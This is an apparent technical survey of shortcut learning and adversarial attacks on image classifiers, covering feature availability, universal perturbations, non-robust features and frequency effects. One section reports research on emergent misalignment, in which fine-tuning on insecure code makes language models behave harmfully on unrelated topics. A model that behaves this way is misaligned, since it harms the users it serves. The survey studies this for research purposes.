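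This result links the training claim to the attack claim, but it is weaker evidence for the attack claim than it looks. The network's output didn't depend on the photograph, so an attacker couldn't change the output by altering it. The experiment therefore doesn't show which direction fails first when a network uses both a simple feature and a complex one.

Ensembles of separately trained networks, a common remedy, still ignored the complex features. Adversarial training, another common remedy, increased the margin somewhat, but only by combining several simple features.

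It is also uncertain why the networks relied on the digits in the stacked images. Digits have high contrast and vary less within a class than photographs of cars do, so the networks may have relied on them because of their contrast or consistency rather than their simple decision boundary.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it regardless of how predictive it is. Earlier experiments had often mixed the two.

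Their artificial data let them set each property independently. Every example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. Each number comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centered on +μ for one label and −μ for the other, so its sign can be used to predict the label. A feature's predictivity is the probability that this prediction is correct, which is 90 percent when μ is 1.28 and 85 percent when μ is 1.04.

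The network never sees these two numbers directly. Its input is a vector with 100 components,

x = α_s · w_s · z_s + α_c · w_c · z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length one. The factor α, called amplification, sets how large the feature is in the input. Hermann and colleagues could also make a feature less available by nesting it, which means passing it through a random network of one or more layers before adding it to the input. The trained model then has to undo those layers to recover the feature. Amplification changes simplicity in the sense of how much the data vary along a direction, while nesting changes how complex a function the model needs.

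Measuring a preference takes some care, because even an ideal classifier makes some use of a shortcut that carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested each trained model on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and computed

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| ),

where n is the number of combinations and ŷ is the model's decision, which can be coded as 0 or 1. For a model that follows only the shortcut, the first sum is 450 and the second is 0, so its reliance is 1. A model that follows only the core feature scores −1. The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. If the two features are equally predictive, the optimal classifier weights them equally and any preference counts as bias.

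When both features were 90 percent predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger amplification. When the difference in amplification was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even if it was less predictive. In one such setting, where the shortcut was 85 percent predictive and its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased this bias.

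Networks without nonlinear activation functions were almost unbiased. A single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, was enough to produce the bias. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, showed the same bias when trained on pictures of a colored circle and a colored square. The shortcut was the circle's color, and its availability was the circle's area. The network relied more on the larger shape's color even when that color was the less reliable guide. This may help explain why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the objects in front of them.

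Hermann and colleagues explain these results with the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so it determines what the network learns. They derived how sensitive the learned function is to the scale of each feature. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the difference between them has the same sign as

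α_s² · μ_s² − α_c² · μ_c²,

so the network leans toward the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. Against a core feature that is 90 percent predictive, a shortcut that is 85 percent predictive wins if its amplification is more than 1.24 times as large. A shortcut that is only 60 percent predictive needs an amplification about five times as large. The product αμ is also the covariance between the scaled feature and the label. Covariance with the target thus plays much the same part here as it did in the models of a policy under optimization pressure, where it set how fast a feature moved.

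The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a trained network. It relies on a polynomial approximation to the ReLU kernel and assumes that examples within a class vary little.

### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

A shortcut can also be easy to learn because it is common. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) split a network's output into eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel. An eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs that the kernel only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. With a squared-error loss and a constant kernel, the error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. A network therefore learns a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue ten times as fast.

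Lim and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for a linear network trained on clustered data and found that larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues. In a typical biased dataset, 95 percent of waterbirds appear in front of water, so the examples that fit the shortcut form the largest clusters, and the network learns them first.

The shortcut keeps its influence after training has converged. When the cluster centers are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

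π_k · m_k / (V + π_k · m_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its center from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster holds 45 percent of the data and another 5 percent, both with centers at distance 1. If V is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the common cluster has more than six times the influence. If V is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Imbalance in the data thus does lasting harm mainly when examples vary a great deal within each cluster.

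These shortcuts arise in linear networks, which Hermann and colleagues found to be almost unbiased. The results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues count reliance as bias only when it exceeds that of the best classifier for the training data, and Lim and colleagues' weights are the best linear fit to those data. A network can therefore rely on a shortcut without any bias toward simplicity, because the shortcut fits most of the examples.

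Lim and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that networks use shortcuts because training tends to maximize the margin. The preference for shortcuts can persist under training methods that limit the margin, so margin maximization can't be the only cause. On real image datasets, they measured a feature's availability by how closely it aligned with the kernel's top eigenfunctions. Shortcut labels were more available than the true labels but less predictive.

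Regularization, which penalizes large weights, can also make a model rely on shortcuts. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025), the label depends only on a core feature, but a spurious feature correlates with the core one. With enough data, ordinary linear regression does not rely on the spurious feature on average. Adding a penalty on squared weights makes it do so, which makes sense because a small core feature needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty discourages large weights. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still increasing with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty for test accuracy will therefore choose a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature.

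### Redirecting the preference

Changing a network's activation function can remove simplicity bias, so the bias is not an unavoidable result of gradient descent. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this on collages of digits and photographs with ten classes. A network with ReLU units relied entirely on the digits, and its accuracy was at chance when only the photograph matched the label. Teney and colleagues then learned new activation functions using two nested loops. The inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and the outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on validation images in which only one half was informative. The resulting functions made new networks favor either the digits or the photographs, depending on the function, although the training data and the optimizer were the same.

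Even with this redirection, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained with only the photographs informative, and with enough training steps the networks gradually went back to relying on the digits. The search also needed validation data that showed which feature was the right one, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut does not have. On ordinary image classification, activation functions learned starting from a ReLU resembled widely used ones and barely improved accuracy. The usual bias toward simplicity therefore suits those tasks well, but Teney and colleagues got better results on several regression, tabular and algorithmic tasks with functions that favored complexity.

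Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, made networks learn the photographs by blocking directions that earlier networks had used. After each round of training on Shah and colleagues' stacked images, Yunis found the three strongest directions in every weight matrix and barred the next network from using them. In the first rounds, swapping the digits between classes made nearly every prediction wrong. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused error rates of more than 60 percent. The networks relied on the photographs only after losing most of the directions that carry the digits, and their error on ordinary held-out images rose as this happened. The method also did not scale to larger image networks, where features from an ensemble built this way gave 30.4 percent accuracy on a related task, against 29.8 percent for an ensemble of networks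 that differed only in their random starting weights.

The optimizer also affects the order in which a network learns features. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, adjusts each step to be roughly the same size in every direction of the weight matrix where the gradient is nonzero. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyzes the difference in two-layer linear networks, where a feature's strength s is the size of its contribution to the correlation between inputs and outputs. Gradient descent learns a feature in time proportional to 1/s, so it learns features one after another, strongest first. A simplified form of Muon increases all features at the same rate until each is complete, which takes time proportional to √s. If one feature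 is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns it in a quarter of the time the weaker one takes, while simplified Muon takes twice as long to learn it.

Dragutinović and colleagues created a shortcut by adding one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that identified the digit. They then tested the trained networks on images in which the pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown. The network trained with SGD followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. With brighter pixels, the ranking changed, and Muon reached a higher peak accuracy than SGD on images without the pixel.

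By most definitions the pixel is the simpler feature, since its position alone gives the answer and a linear function can detect it. SGD still favored the digit when the pixel was faint, and favored the pixel shortcut only when the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature. "Simple features first" is therefore a misleading description of SGD here unless "simple" includes a feature's strength.

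Muon doesn't always remove simplicity bias. Networks that Yunis trained with Muon on the stacked images still ignored the photographs. This may be because equalizing a step across directions only helps features that already appear in the gradient, and a network that hasn't begun to recognize trucks gets little gradient toward recognizing them.

Learning features one at a time also has benefits. In another task, Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks to translate the same four symbols between seven input formats and seven output formats, but showed them only 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with SGD found the shared structure and translated the remaining pairings correctly, while the one trained with simplified Muon fitted the 14 pairings perfectly but failed on most of the others.

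### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty and colleagues tested their description-length account's prediction that models switch from shortcuts to better rules. The task was to classify images of digits as below or above 5. Each image contained three clues: the digit's shape, a color correlated with the label, and a small watermark in the last column of pixels. The training data came from several environments, each with its own set of watermarks. Color was easy to learn but unreliable. The watermarks were very informative about the training data, but using them required memorizing every pattern, and they would be useless in a new environment.

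To estimate how many bits each clue takes to describe, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only that clue predicted the label. They added up how much worse the networks did on new examples during training than at the end. A clue therefore counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. They measured each clue without a competing one, so the estimate does not depend on which clue the network ends up preferring.

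When ordinary networks were trained on datasets of different sizes, the sizes at which they switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes across all configurations. Making the color less reliable let networks switch from color to shape with less data, and adding more watermark patterns meant they needed more data to switch from shape to watermarks. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

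More data therefore helped at first and did harm later. With little data the networks used color, with a moderate amount they relied mainly on shape, and with a great deal they turned to the watermarks. Simplicity bias had kept the networks from relying on the watermarks, a complex shortcut, until they had enough data to learn it. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could have a similar effect, because a network that has already learned a great deal about its inputs needs fewer examples to learn a complex feature.

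In Shah and colleagues' stacked images, the digit predicts the label perfectly, so switching to the photograph can never save any bits, and the account predicts that the network won't switch however much data it is trained on. Where the linear feature was right only 95 percent of the time, the account predicts that the network will eventually switch to the banded features, and results from a single sample size can't rule that out.

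### What planted features can show about natural data

When researchers plant the features themselves, they can hold predictivity fixed, change only a feature's size, and attribute any change in which feature the network uses to size. They can also test the network on inputs where the features predict different labels, which shows what it relies on more directly than its accuracy does. Morwani and colleagues point out that this approach is popular partly because it avoids the need for a general and rigorous definition of a feature, which researchers don't have.

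The same control limits what the experiments show about natural data. They show that networks can ignore a better but less available feature, but they don't measure how often this situation arises in natural datasets. In several of the experiments, at least one feature predicts the label perfectly, and the features occupy separate parts of the image. Natural features are usually only partly predictive and hard to separate. Marty and colleagues note that a network may then blend several features, in which case no single feature dominates and researchers can't identify when one dominant feature replaces another.

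Hermann and colleagues came closer to natural data with Waterbirds, a set of images of birds in front of land or water. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99 percent and raised that of the background. Accuracy on birds against a mismatched background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. They inferred that the background was more available than the bird. On its own, this inference is close to circular, because it uses the networks' reliance on the background as evidence of availability, which is meant to explain that reliance. They then got stronger evidence by enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or taking away the background's color. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird.

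Even these tests need someone to specify the two features in advance. A reward model learns from human preferences that may reflect dozens of overlapping qualities, and nobody has a complete list of them. Experiments with planted features are a good reason to check a reward model for large, common and easily extracted features, such as length, but they can't rule out that the model relies on a complex feature nobody thought to test.

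### General and narrow misalignment in language models

In language models, the competing solutions can be behaviors that nobody planted as features. Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a general one, to behave harmfully on any subject. Questions about other subjects help show which rule the model learned, much as images in which the digit and pixel indicate different labels help show which feature a classifier uses.

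If the general solution is easier for training to reach, narrow solutions that fit the data equally well should be hard to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for such narrow solutions by varying the learning rate schedule. None of the strong runs produced better behavior on other subjects while keeping training loss at or below the original's. The search covered 29 schedules but only one model and one subject, and changing the learning rate is a mild intervention. A narrow solution might well appear with a different training objective or with harmless examples mixed into the data.

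Different narrow datasets seem to push a model toward much the same solution. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* compares the weight changes from several such datasets and finds that the changes point in similar directions and share a low-dimensional subspace. The changes can also be very small. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model by training rank-1 adapters on just nine layers. A rank-1 adapter is about the simplest change one can make to a weight matrix, since two vectors specify it.

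This is consistent with general misalignment being simple in the low-dimensional sense, but it does not prove that narrow misalignment is more complex. Showing that would require comparing the two solutions on a common measure, such as the size of the weight change each needs to reach the same training loss. The pretrained model also affects which solution is easy. Zhang and colleagues could use a model's internal activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward.

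Emergent misalignment is hard to measure reliably. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. With lengths equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that longer test prompts substantially change the misalignment measured on a standard benchmark. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. The preference for a general solution is therefore much less secure evidence for simplicity bias than the experiments with digits and pixels.

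## Attacks on image classifiers: which input directions fail

Attacks on trained image classifiers find input directions that cause errors across many images and many networks. These directions are often simple in the linear and low-dimensional senses. But they tend to look like noise to people, seldom follow the directions along which images vary most, and are not tied to a particular frequency range.

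### Searching within a budget

An attacker with no limits could replace one image with another, so researchers limit the size of the change with a budget. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each pixel. An ℓ2 budget caps the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes a gradient step that changes the image to increase the classifier's loss. If the change exceeds the budget, PGD returns to the nearest permitted image. It repeats this for ten to a hundred steps.

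A linear classifier needs no search. With a weight w_i on each input, changing the inputs by δ_i changes the score by the sum of w_i · δ_i. If no δ_i may be larger than ε in either direction, then

Σ w_i · δ_i ≤ ε · Σ |w_i|.

The two sides are equal when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a cap of ε = 0.1, the score shifts by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the shift would typically be about 0.03. Under the same cap, the largest possible shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

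Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their linear explanation on this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks share the weakness of linear models because designers choose components that behave almost linearly, since these are easier to train. Earlier speculation had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The paper's fast gradient sign method treats the network as linear around one image and moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of the loss gradient.

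The method is exact for linear classifiers. On one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range. Under the same limit, a nonlinear network that classified all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4 percent. The main evidence for the explanation was that the method succeeded with a single gradient computation.

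The linear view could also explain why attacks transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a nonlinear network and compared its errors with those of two other models. On images that both the network and a linear model misclassified, the linear model chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The same comparison with a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to a learned center, gave 54.3 percent.

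Later work contradicted the strict form of the explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. This doesn't rule out a weaker form, because a score can keep rising across many pieces even if its slope changes at each boundary. The weaker form is consistent with Bubeck and colleagues' proof that one gradient step usually flips the output of a random network. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists local linearity as one of several explanations still in use.

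### One change that works on many images

A gradient depends on the image, so the best direction could differ from image to image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change that would fool a network on most images. Their algorithm builds up a perturbation v by going through a set of images. When v doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would move the image across the decision boundary, adds it to v, and then brings v back within the size limit.

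Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbation v from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and tested it on 50,000 others. When v could change each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, it changed the predicted label of 77.8 to 93.7 percent of the new images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. When its ℓ2 length was instead limited to 2,000, about 4 percent of the length of an average image, it changed 82.0 to 90.3 percent of the labels. Random perturbations of the same length changed only about 10 percent of one network's labels.

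To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest change that fooled the network on each of many images and compared the directions of these changes. The directions were strongly correlated. They then kept the 100 dimensions, out of roughly 150,000 in the input, that best captured these directions. A random vector of length 2,000 within this subspace fooled the network on nearly 38 percent of new images. Knowing the subspace therefore helps an attacker considerably, although a random vector from it does much worse than the optimized one.

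The subspace contains many universal perturbations. When the algorithm processed the images in a different order, it produced perturbations nearly at right angles to the earlier ones. This variety makes it hard to train a network to resist them. After one network was trained further on images with universal perturbations added, its fooling rate was 76.2 percent against a newly computed perturbation, down from 93.7 percent before. After a second round, the rate was 80.0 percent.

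A universal perturbation is also much larger than the change an attacker needs for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random change must have a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. In theory, this is √d times the length of the smallest change that works, where d is the number of input dimensions, so the smallest change has a length of about 50, one fortieth of the universal perturbation's. A shorter step along the universal direction would fool the network on some images, but the gap suggests that the shared direction is rarely the first to fail. The evidence that images share a weakness is stronger for the subspace than for any one direction in it.

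### The link to the Jacobian

Researchers can also find the weak directions from a layer's Jacobian J, without locating any decision boundary. J is the matrix of slopes of the layer's outputs with respect to each pixel. A small change δ to the image changes those outputs by approximately J · δ, so the top singular vector of J is the direction in which a change of fixed size alters the outputs most.

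In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) stacked the Jacobians of 64 images into one matrix and computed a generalized top singular vector, measuring the size of a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel. The resulting perturbations, again limited to 10 per pixel, changed 52 percent of labels on VGG-16, 60 percent on VGG-19 and 44 percent on ResNet50. The earlier algorithm, given 128 images, changed roughly 20 percent. The fast gradient sign method is a special case of this approach that uses one image and treats the loss as the only output.

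A larger singular value did not reliably mean a more effective attack. In VGG-19, an early layer with a singular value of 785 gave the 60 percent rate, while a later layer with a value of 3,064 gave 52 percent. Layers have different scales, so their singular values are hard to compare. A large disturbance in a hidden layer also may not change the label, because later layers may not respond to it. The Jacobian therefore shows where a network is sensitive, but an attacker still has to test which of those sensitivities can change the label.

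Both kinds of universal perturbation transfer between networks. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53 percent of labels on each of the other five networks. In Khrulkov and Oseledets' experiments, VGG-19's perturbation fooled VGG-16 60 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for VGG-16's own. The most effective perturbations looked like patterns of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that most image networks learn to detect edges in their early layers, so false edges disrupt all of them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) attributes transfer to similar overlaps between the features inside different networks.

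Removing a suspected subspace is a more direct test than drawing random vectors from it. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) derives a subspace from a network's structure at a given input. Deleting the part of each perturbation that lay in this subspace reduced attack success from 28.01 to 9.20 percent, while deleting a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it only to 25.42 percent. About a third of the original success rate remained, so the subspace accounts for most of the effect. Because the subspace depends on the input, the result is evidence that each image has few weak directions, but not that all images share them.

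### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many weak directions do not correspond to crude features that a person could name, even if the directions are linear and few. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation by changing the input within a given limit. In their account, the training objective does not favor robust features, because both kinds improve accuracy.

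Their main experiment used deliberately wrong labels. For each training image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, and relabeled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog could be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. The new network could do well on this test only if the perturbations carried real information about the classes.

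On CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10 percent, the new network scored 63.3 percent when the targets were random. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7 percent. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the two scores were 87.9 and 64.4 percent. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that people cannot see but that help classify ordinary photographs.

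Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. They trained five other architectures on images perturbed using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, as expected if these architectures and the ResNet-50 pick up similar non-robust features.

A feature that people cannot interpret may still be computationally simple. The perturbation that fooled the linear classifier of 3s and 7s was only the sign of its weights, yet a person would not recognize either digit in it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that networks respond to small, predictive parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, so some non-robust features may be parts of meaningful ones. The relabeling experiment shows that weak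 directions can be predictive, but it does not measure how complex they are.

Researchers dispute whether non-robust features are useful in general. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made images containing only robust or only non-robust features, trained networks on them with different objectives, and compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained by the same method on ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained on non-robust features reached 64.5 percent of the usual accuracy with ordinary labeled training, but only 7.4 percent with contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of an image without using labels. Networks trained on robust features reached 88.0 percent with labeled training and 77.5 percent with contrastive learning. Both sets of features came from networks trained on labels, so that origin alone cannot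 explain why only the non-robust features did so poorly with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

### Which errors appear at the smallest budgets

Some adversarial examples don't rely on a predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabeling experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0 and 33.4 percent, the second figure well below the original. It then separated attacks that manipulate features of the data from those that exploit a quirk in one network's weights, which it calls adversarial bugs.

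The test uses four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same predictive features but not the same quirks. An attack that substantially changes the other networks' average output has therefore probably manipulated a feature, while one that hardly changes it has probably found a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks that changed the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between images of the two classes.

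| Cap on each pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With ordinary training, most errors at the smallest budget were bugs, but almost none of those at the largest budget were. The bugs occurred where the loss changes sharply, and sharpness-aware training, which favors weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, removed many of them. It did not protect the shared features. The smallest change that manipulated them had an average length of 0.38 with both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 with adversarial training.

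These results count against the general form of the attack claim. As attacks are allowed to change the image more, the first errors on CIFAR-10 come largely from irregular blind spots in one network, and later errors come mainly from predictive directions that networks share. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is a matter of degree, and the measure assumes that separately trained networks learn similar features. But the trend is steep, and it also held on a dataset of house numbers.

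The experiments also show limits to what cleaning the data can achieve. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set restricted to the features of an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on it gave some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way kept 42.2 percent accuracy against perturbations capped at 3/255, compared with 3.7 percent for a standard network. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0 percent, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 percent. The network had gone back to using non-robust features, apparently because the filtered images still contained them as parts of robust ones.

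### Directions with little variance

Principal component analysis ranks the directions in a dataset by how much the data vary along them. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) reported that adversarial images had unusually large values on the low-ranked components. If large, common features were the most vulnerable to attack, perturbations would follow the top-ranked components instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) traced the large values on MNIST to border pixels that are blank in nearly every real image, and found no detectable difference between real and adversarial images on CIFAR.

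More recent evidence supports the narrower claim that adversarial perturbations avoid the directions of greatest variance, without necessarily concentrating in those of least variance. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the top components contribute very little to the perturbations and that individual components in the middle of the ranking contribute most.

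A classifier must use low-variance directions when the high-variance ones do not fully separate the classes. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing size varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have larger wings than the smallest birds, so a classifier also needs a low-variance feature such as the presence of a beak. Classifiers learn slowly along low-variance directions, and training may stop before the boundary is a safe distance from the examples. The bias toward high-variance features that produces shortcuts can therefore also leave a low-variance feature partly learned and easy to attack.

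*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found that giving a classifier more principal components improves accuracy on clean images but exposes it to more features that may be non-robust.

### Frequency depends on data and training

An image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail and texture. Researchers often assumed that classifiers' weakness lay in the high frequencies, because many adversarial perturbations look like fine noise and blurring images seemed to help as a defense.

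*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) restricted attacks to one frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks worked best on ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, but low-frequency attacks worked best after adversarial training. Networks trained on ImageNet were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies both before and after adversarial training, which made them more robust across the spectrum. The ImageNet networks also depended more on low frequencies for accuracy. When training omitted 90 percent of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum, accuracy fell by about 2 percent on CIFAR-10 and about 35 percent on ImageNet.

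Other studies mostly agree that no frequency band is always the weakest. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that a perturbation's frequencies depend on both the dataset and the model's bias toward certain frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that a standard ImageNet model relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The main exception is *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024), which finds perturbations in the upper part of the low frequencies across three datasets and four convolutional networks. That study measures which frequencies an attack alters most, whereas Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies were enough for an attack to succeed, so the two results need not conflict.

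The frequencies that do the most damage also depend on the model's architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered the high frequencies out of attacked images. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 recovered from zero to about 40 percent accuracy at the best filter setting, so much of the damage came from the middle and high frequencies. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the low and middle frequencies did more of the damage. For models that combine images with language, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that attacks were highly effective whether they used only low frequencies, only high frequencies or the whole spectrum.

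A perturbation's frequencies can also correlate with robustness without causing it. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity. Across these networks and their controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of perturbation energy in a middle band that people rely on to recognize objects. But training other networks to favor that band did not improve their robustness and sometimes reduced it. Training networks to favor low frequencies helped only modestly, even though it shifted their frequency reliance much more than brain alignment had. The frequency pattern seems to be a by-product of whatever makes brain-aligned networks more robust.

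### Gain per unit of allowed change

All these attacks look for the direction that raises the loss most for each unit of permitted change, so the direction they find depends partly on how the budget defines that change. In the linear example, suppose one of the 1,000 weights is 0.1 and the rest stay at 0.01. If the budget caps the change to each input, every input moves by the same amount, which looks like noise across the whole image, and the large weight supplies about 1 percent of the shift in the output. Under an ℓ2 budget, the input with the large weight moves ten times as far as the others and supplies about 9 percent. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes (an ℓ1 budget), the best attack changes only that input, which can look like a single bright pixel.

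A feature's scale matters for the same reason. Ilyas and colleagues analyze two classes with Gaussian features, where the best classifier weights each independent feature by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. A second has a mean of +0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Either feature alone gives the right answer 84 percent of the time, but the first gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 10. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker puts 99 percent of the squared change into the second feature. If the budget measured each change in the feature's own standard deviations, the attacker would divide it equally. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, this kind of classifier is least vulnerable to an ℓ2 attack when the variance is the same in every direction.

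Hermann and colleagues found that networks in training relied more on the feature that was larger in the input. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget instead prefers the smaller of two equally predictive features, provided the network has learned to use it. The networks trained on Shah and colleagues' stacked images had not learned to use the photographs, so this condition was not met.

Attacks also look noisy partly because of the search method. Maiya and colleagues point out that attacks with a cap on each pixel take the sign of the gradient, which turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because Shao and colleagues found similar spectra with an ℓ2 budget. Restricting where the attacker searches has a larger effect. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the compressed code from which a generative model produces an image, and its perturbations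 are smooth and low in frequency, while pixel-based attacks spread their energy to higher frequencies. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on the number of nonzero entries to Khrulkov and Oseledets' method, which confines the universal perturbation to a small part of the image.

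## Attacks traced to internal features

The directions in which a network is vulnerable depend on how it represents features internally, and researchers have worked out two mechanisms in detail. In feature averaging, training merges many features into one direction, so small changes to all of them add up. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and changing one feature disturbs others. With either mechanism, a perturbation can look like noise in the input but follow a single, predictable direction inside the network.

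### Many clusters, one direction

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studied data that fall into k clusters in d dimensions, with each cluster labeled +1 or −1. The cluster centers have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, so the clusters are far apart and a robust classifier is possible.

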